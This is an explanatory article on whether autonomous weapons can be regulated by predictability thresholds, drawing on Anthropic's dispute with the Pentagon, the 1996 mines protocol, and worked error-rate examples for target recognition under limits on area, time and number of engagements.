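In a public statement on 26 February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might eventually prove important for national defence, but that frontier AI models were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said that supplying a model for this purpose would put soldiers and civilians at risk, and that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on improving reliability.

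Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the Pentagon did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions. The Pentagon later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

Anthropic objected to the models' performance and left open the possibility that better models could do the job. Its objection did not depend on whether the models were deterministic or kept learning in use. The Pentagon's reply was mainly about who should decide how the armed forces use a product they have bought, and did not really address Anthropic's objection. Forecasting the weapon's effects requires knowledge of how the model fails, which the supplier may know more about, and of the mission, which the customer knows more about.

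Neither side gave a number in its public argument. "Not reliable enough" implies that some level of reliability would be enough, but Anthropic did not say what error rate would change its mind.

### Can a rule work without an agreed threshold?

The main objection to making predictability a rule is that there is no threshold for it. If nobody can say how predictable a weapon must be, each state can declare that its own weapons pass. Researchers have ways to measure predictability in AI agents, but none of these measures has an agreed threshold for weapons.

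"Adequately predictable" would be no vaguer than other standards that IHL already relies on without numerical thresholds. No treaty specifies how many civilian deaths are "excessive" for a given military advantage, or exactly which precautions are "feasible". States disagree about particular cases, but the rules still give lawyers a reason to stop some attacks and courts a basis for judging others.

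The convention has also agreed on numerical thresholds before. Its 1996 protocol on mines covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and each must have a backup that deactivates it. After 120 days, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine. If 10% fail to self-destruct, the backup has to disable 99% of those:

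0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Ireland cited this protocol on 2 September as a precedent for technical requirements that go beyond general IHL. Its thresholds concern what the mines do, so a manufacturer can meet them with any mechanism that works.

A threshold for target recognition would be harder to write than the one for mines. By the 3/n rule, a manufacturer could test about 3,000 mines and, if none was still live after 120 days, be 95% confident of meeting the one-in-1,000 limit. A similar trial of a target recogniser would need about 3,000 encounters with civilian vehicles, and the result would apply only to places with similar vehicles, weather and terrain. The result also wouldn't cover an enemy who deliberately disguised tanks as lorries. A useful threshold for autonomous weapons would therefore have to specify the conditions in which it applies as well as the permitted error rate.

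### Limits on targets, area and time

States can also make a weapon's effects easier to foresee by restricting its targets and where and when it operates. The ICRC proposed this in 2021, and the drafts included it among the measures for human judgement and control. By September, the wording covered limits on the types of target and on the duration, geographical scope and scale of operations. These limits are probably still in the final report, since Human Rights Watch does not list them among the deletions.

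Suppose a drone searches for tanks in an area that has two civilian vehicles per square kilometre when it arrives. Each hour, one more civilian vehicle enters each square kilometre. The drone examines every vehicle once, so over h hours in an area of A square kilometres it examines

A × (2 + h)

civilian vehicles. If it has a probability q of mistaking each one for a tank, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among n vehicles is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

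| Area and time | Civilian vehicles | Chance of a mistake if q = 1% | Chance of a mistake if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km² for 8 hours | 1,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 4 km² for 8 hours | 40 | 33% | 87% |
| 4 km² for half an hour | 10 | 10% | 40% |
| An area with no civilian vehicles | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The calculation is the same for hand-written rules, a frozen network or a network that learns in flight, as long as q is correct. If the network learns in flight, q could change during the mission, but a short mission leaves less time for q to change.

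Tighter limits also make it easier to estimate q. An officer who has just seen pictures of a small area knows roughly which vehicles are there and whether the network was tested on similar ones. Eight hours later, that knowledge may be out of date because a column of refugees might have arrived.

In the third row, the chance of a mistake is still 10% or 40%, depending on q. No commander could treat those figures as equivalent, so good tests are still needed under tighter limits. Tests matter less only when the area contains almost nothing the weapon could wrongly attack. A ship's gun that fires only at fast objects over an empty sea can have a fairly uncertain error rate and still be unlikely to hit a civilian.

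The mistakes may not be independent either. If a frozen network mistakes one model of tractor for a tank, it may attack every tractor of that model in the area. Limiting the number of attacks helps, because a drone that can fire only twice before a person has to approve more can make at most two mistakes, whatever its error rate. The December draft mentioned the number of engagements, and one observer delegation asked in September to restore those words in place of the vaguer "scale".

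Simple software can enforce some of these limits. A separate program can compare the drone's position with a map, run a timer and count shots, much as a monitor can keep an experimental aircraft above a minimum height. The program would need protection from jamming, which could prevent it from detecting that the drone has left its area. This approach doesn't work for the limit on target types, which depends on the same recognition software that may be making the mistakes.

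The usefulness of a limit on area also depends heavily on what else is in the area, as the Patriot shows. Patriot batteries defended particular places, but in 2003 they shared the airspace with thousands of friendly flights. A limit on area would have helped only if it had also kept friendly aircraft away, which would have been difficult near their own bases.

Strict limits also make a weapon less useful. An army that can send a drone to search only four square kilometres for half an hour must already know roughly where the tanks are. But the armed forces most interested in autonomous weapons often want them for situations in which the enemy is hard to find and jamming prevents the drone from contacting a human operator.
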